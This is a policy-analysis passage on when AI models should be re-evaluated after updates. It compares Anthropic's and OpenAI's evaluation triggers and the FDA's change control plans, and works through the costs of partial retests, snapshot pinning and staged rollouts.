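Anthropic's earlier rules required it to repeat its evaluations at fixed intervals, originally every three months. In 2024 it finished one round three days late and then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic (2026)). Its October 2024 policy also called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute.

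The first policy also had a safety buffer. The evaluations were meant to warn early enough that a model with up to six times the effective compute would still be below the danger threshold. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its methods could not predict that far ahead with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. This is a good reason not to clear a much larger model based on its predecessor's tests.

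The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. The April 2025 revision requires them for every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and also when new conditions of use, such as allowing customers to fine-tune a model, make an earlier report no longer reasonably applicable. Incremental updates need a full evaluation only if they bring an unexpected, significant increase in capability.

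OpenAI can discover an unexpected increase in capability only by testing, so the framework uses automated tests to decide which models need closer study. This resembles double sampling in manufacturing, where inspectors use a small first sample to decide the clear cases and take a second sample for the rest. Inspectors measure the same thing in both samples, but automated tests may measure something different from the closer study. For example, an automated biology quiz may not reveal that a model has become much better at guiding someone through laboratory work.

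Both companies' current triggers depend on words such as "significantly", which the companies interpret themselves. A compute threshold is easier for an outsider to check, but it can miss improvements that need little extra training, such as better tools. A direct judgement of capability is more relevant than a compute threshold, but someone independent needs to be able to examine it.

Developers can also use forecasts to take precautions earlier. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, which the company treats as met if it either observes or expects the doubling. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article co-credited to a bot, quotes a company filing of 10 November in which Anthropic says it has met the threshold based on expected future models, not current ones. According to the article, the system card for Anthropic's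 newest model, dated a day earlier, says that this model had probably not met the threshold. A wrong forecast here would lead to some unnecessary precautions, but a wrong forecast used to skip a test could let a dangerous model go into use, so skipping a test should require much stronger evidence.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed a law that would require assessments earlier. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before training a new frontier model or using one internally. The new model can't have been fully tested by then, so the assessment would have to rely partly on evidence from its predecessors.

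### Approving a range of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a different solution for medical software. A manufacturer normally needs fresh permission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application. FDA guidance for AI software recommends that a plan contain three parts:

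- **Description of modifications.** The specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- **Modification protocol.** How it will collect data, retrain the software, test each change and release it, including the criteria for passing.
- **Impact assessment.** The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls the risks.

For a hypothetical program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, the plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided that each new version's stroke detection rate is no more than 2 percentage points below the authorised version's on scans the developers have never seen. A version that fails this test can't be released under the plan, and neither can one that looks for tumours, because that would be a new use.

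Under the plan, the manufacturer doesn't need another FDA review but still has to test every new version, so the plan relies less on old results than the EU's exemption does. Its main assumption is that the FDA can judge a change from its description and the test method, without seeing the new version. Testing each time is justified, since retraining BERT with only a new random seed changed several per cent of its answers.

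The approach suits a program with one task and a known right answer for each scan. It is harder to apply to general chatbots, because no developer can list in advance everything a new generation will do differently. A buyer with a narrower use could still adopt it. For example, GDS could decide beforehand which models GOV.UK Chat may switch to, which questions each must answer and what margin applies, and require a fresh review for anything else.

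The law also guards against biocreep. Manufacturers often get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, they must compare the new device with the version that the FDA originally authorised.

### Pinning, partial retests and staged rollout

Retesting everything is slow. The EU's Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk, which is about as long as the average gap between recent Gemini Flash releases. Whether a test is worth its cost depends on how likely the update is to contain a serious fault, how likely the test is to find it and how much harm the fault would do. If these are *q*, *d* and *H*, and the test costs *C* (including the cost of delay), testing is worthwhile when

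*q* × *d* × *H* > *C*

Suppose one update in 20 has a serious fault. A test of critical questions costs £2,000 and finds half of these faults. A full retest costs £20,000 and finds 80%, including all those the smaller test finds.

| Choice | Extra cost | Extra chance of finding a fault | Worthwhile if the fault would cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical questions instead of no test | £2,000 | 50 points | £80,000 |
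| Full retest instead of critical questions | £18,000 | 30 points | £1.2 million |

With these invented figures, a company that could lose £300,000 should test only the critical questions. A hospital or a bank might well need the full retest. The hardest figure to estimate is *q*, because a company can learn how often updates bring serious faults only by testing several updates thoroughly.

Pinning a snapshot lets a company put off the decision and keep using its old results, with only an occasional check for changes in the serving stack or in what users ask. But pinning keeps the old version's faults, and it ends when the provider retires the model. The company may then have to move up several releases at once, as GDS did if it stayed with Sonnet 4 until it was retired. Pinning is most useful for giving the company time to test a successor while both versions are still available.

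A partial retest should include the critical questions and any that earlier versions got wrong in a harmful way. Questions that the old version answered correctly only some of the time are also informative, because small changes in a model can easily affect the answers. None of these questions can show whether the model has got worse in ways the company didn't expect, so the test also needs a random sample of ordinary requests. If an update breaks 2% of requests, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one broken request.

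In a staged rollout, the company sends a small share of real requests to the new version and increases that share if nothing goes wrong. The EU's Code lists gradually expanding access as a possible safety measure. If a service receives 10,000 requests a day and the new version makes a serious mistake on one in 1,000, a full release would cause about 300 such mistakes in a month. A rollout to 1% of requests would cause about three, with a 95% chance of at least one that the company could notice.

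Real requests can also reveal problems that nobody wrote a test for, as when Claude's users noticed the August 2025 faults that Anthropic's evaluations had missed. If the company randomly assigns requests to the two versions over the same period, changes in what people ask affect both equally.

A staged rollout works only if someone notices the mistakes. A developer soon finds out that a program doesn't run, but a person who gets plausible, incorrect tax advice may not find out for months. When mistakes are hard to notice, the company can first run the new version in the background, without showing users its answers, and have experts compare a sample of them with the old version's. This roughly doubles the computing cost but puts no users at risk.

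Some releases can't be staged safely because the harm is irreversible, so the full retest has to come before the release. A developer can withdraw a hosted model at the first sign of trouble, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. One successful attack may also do lasting damage.
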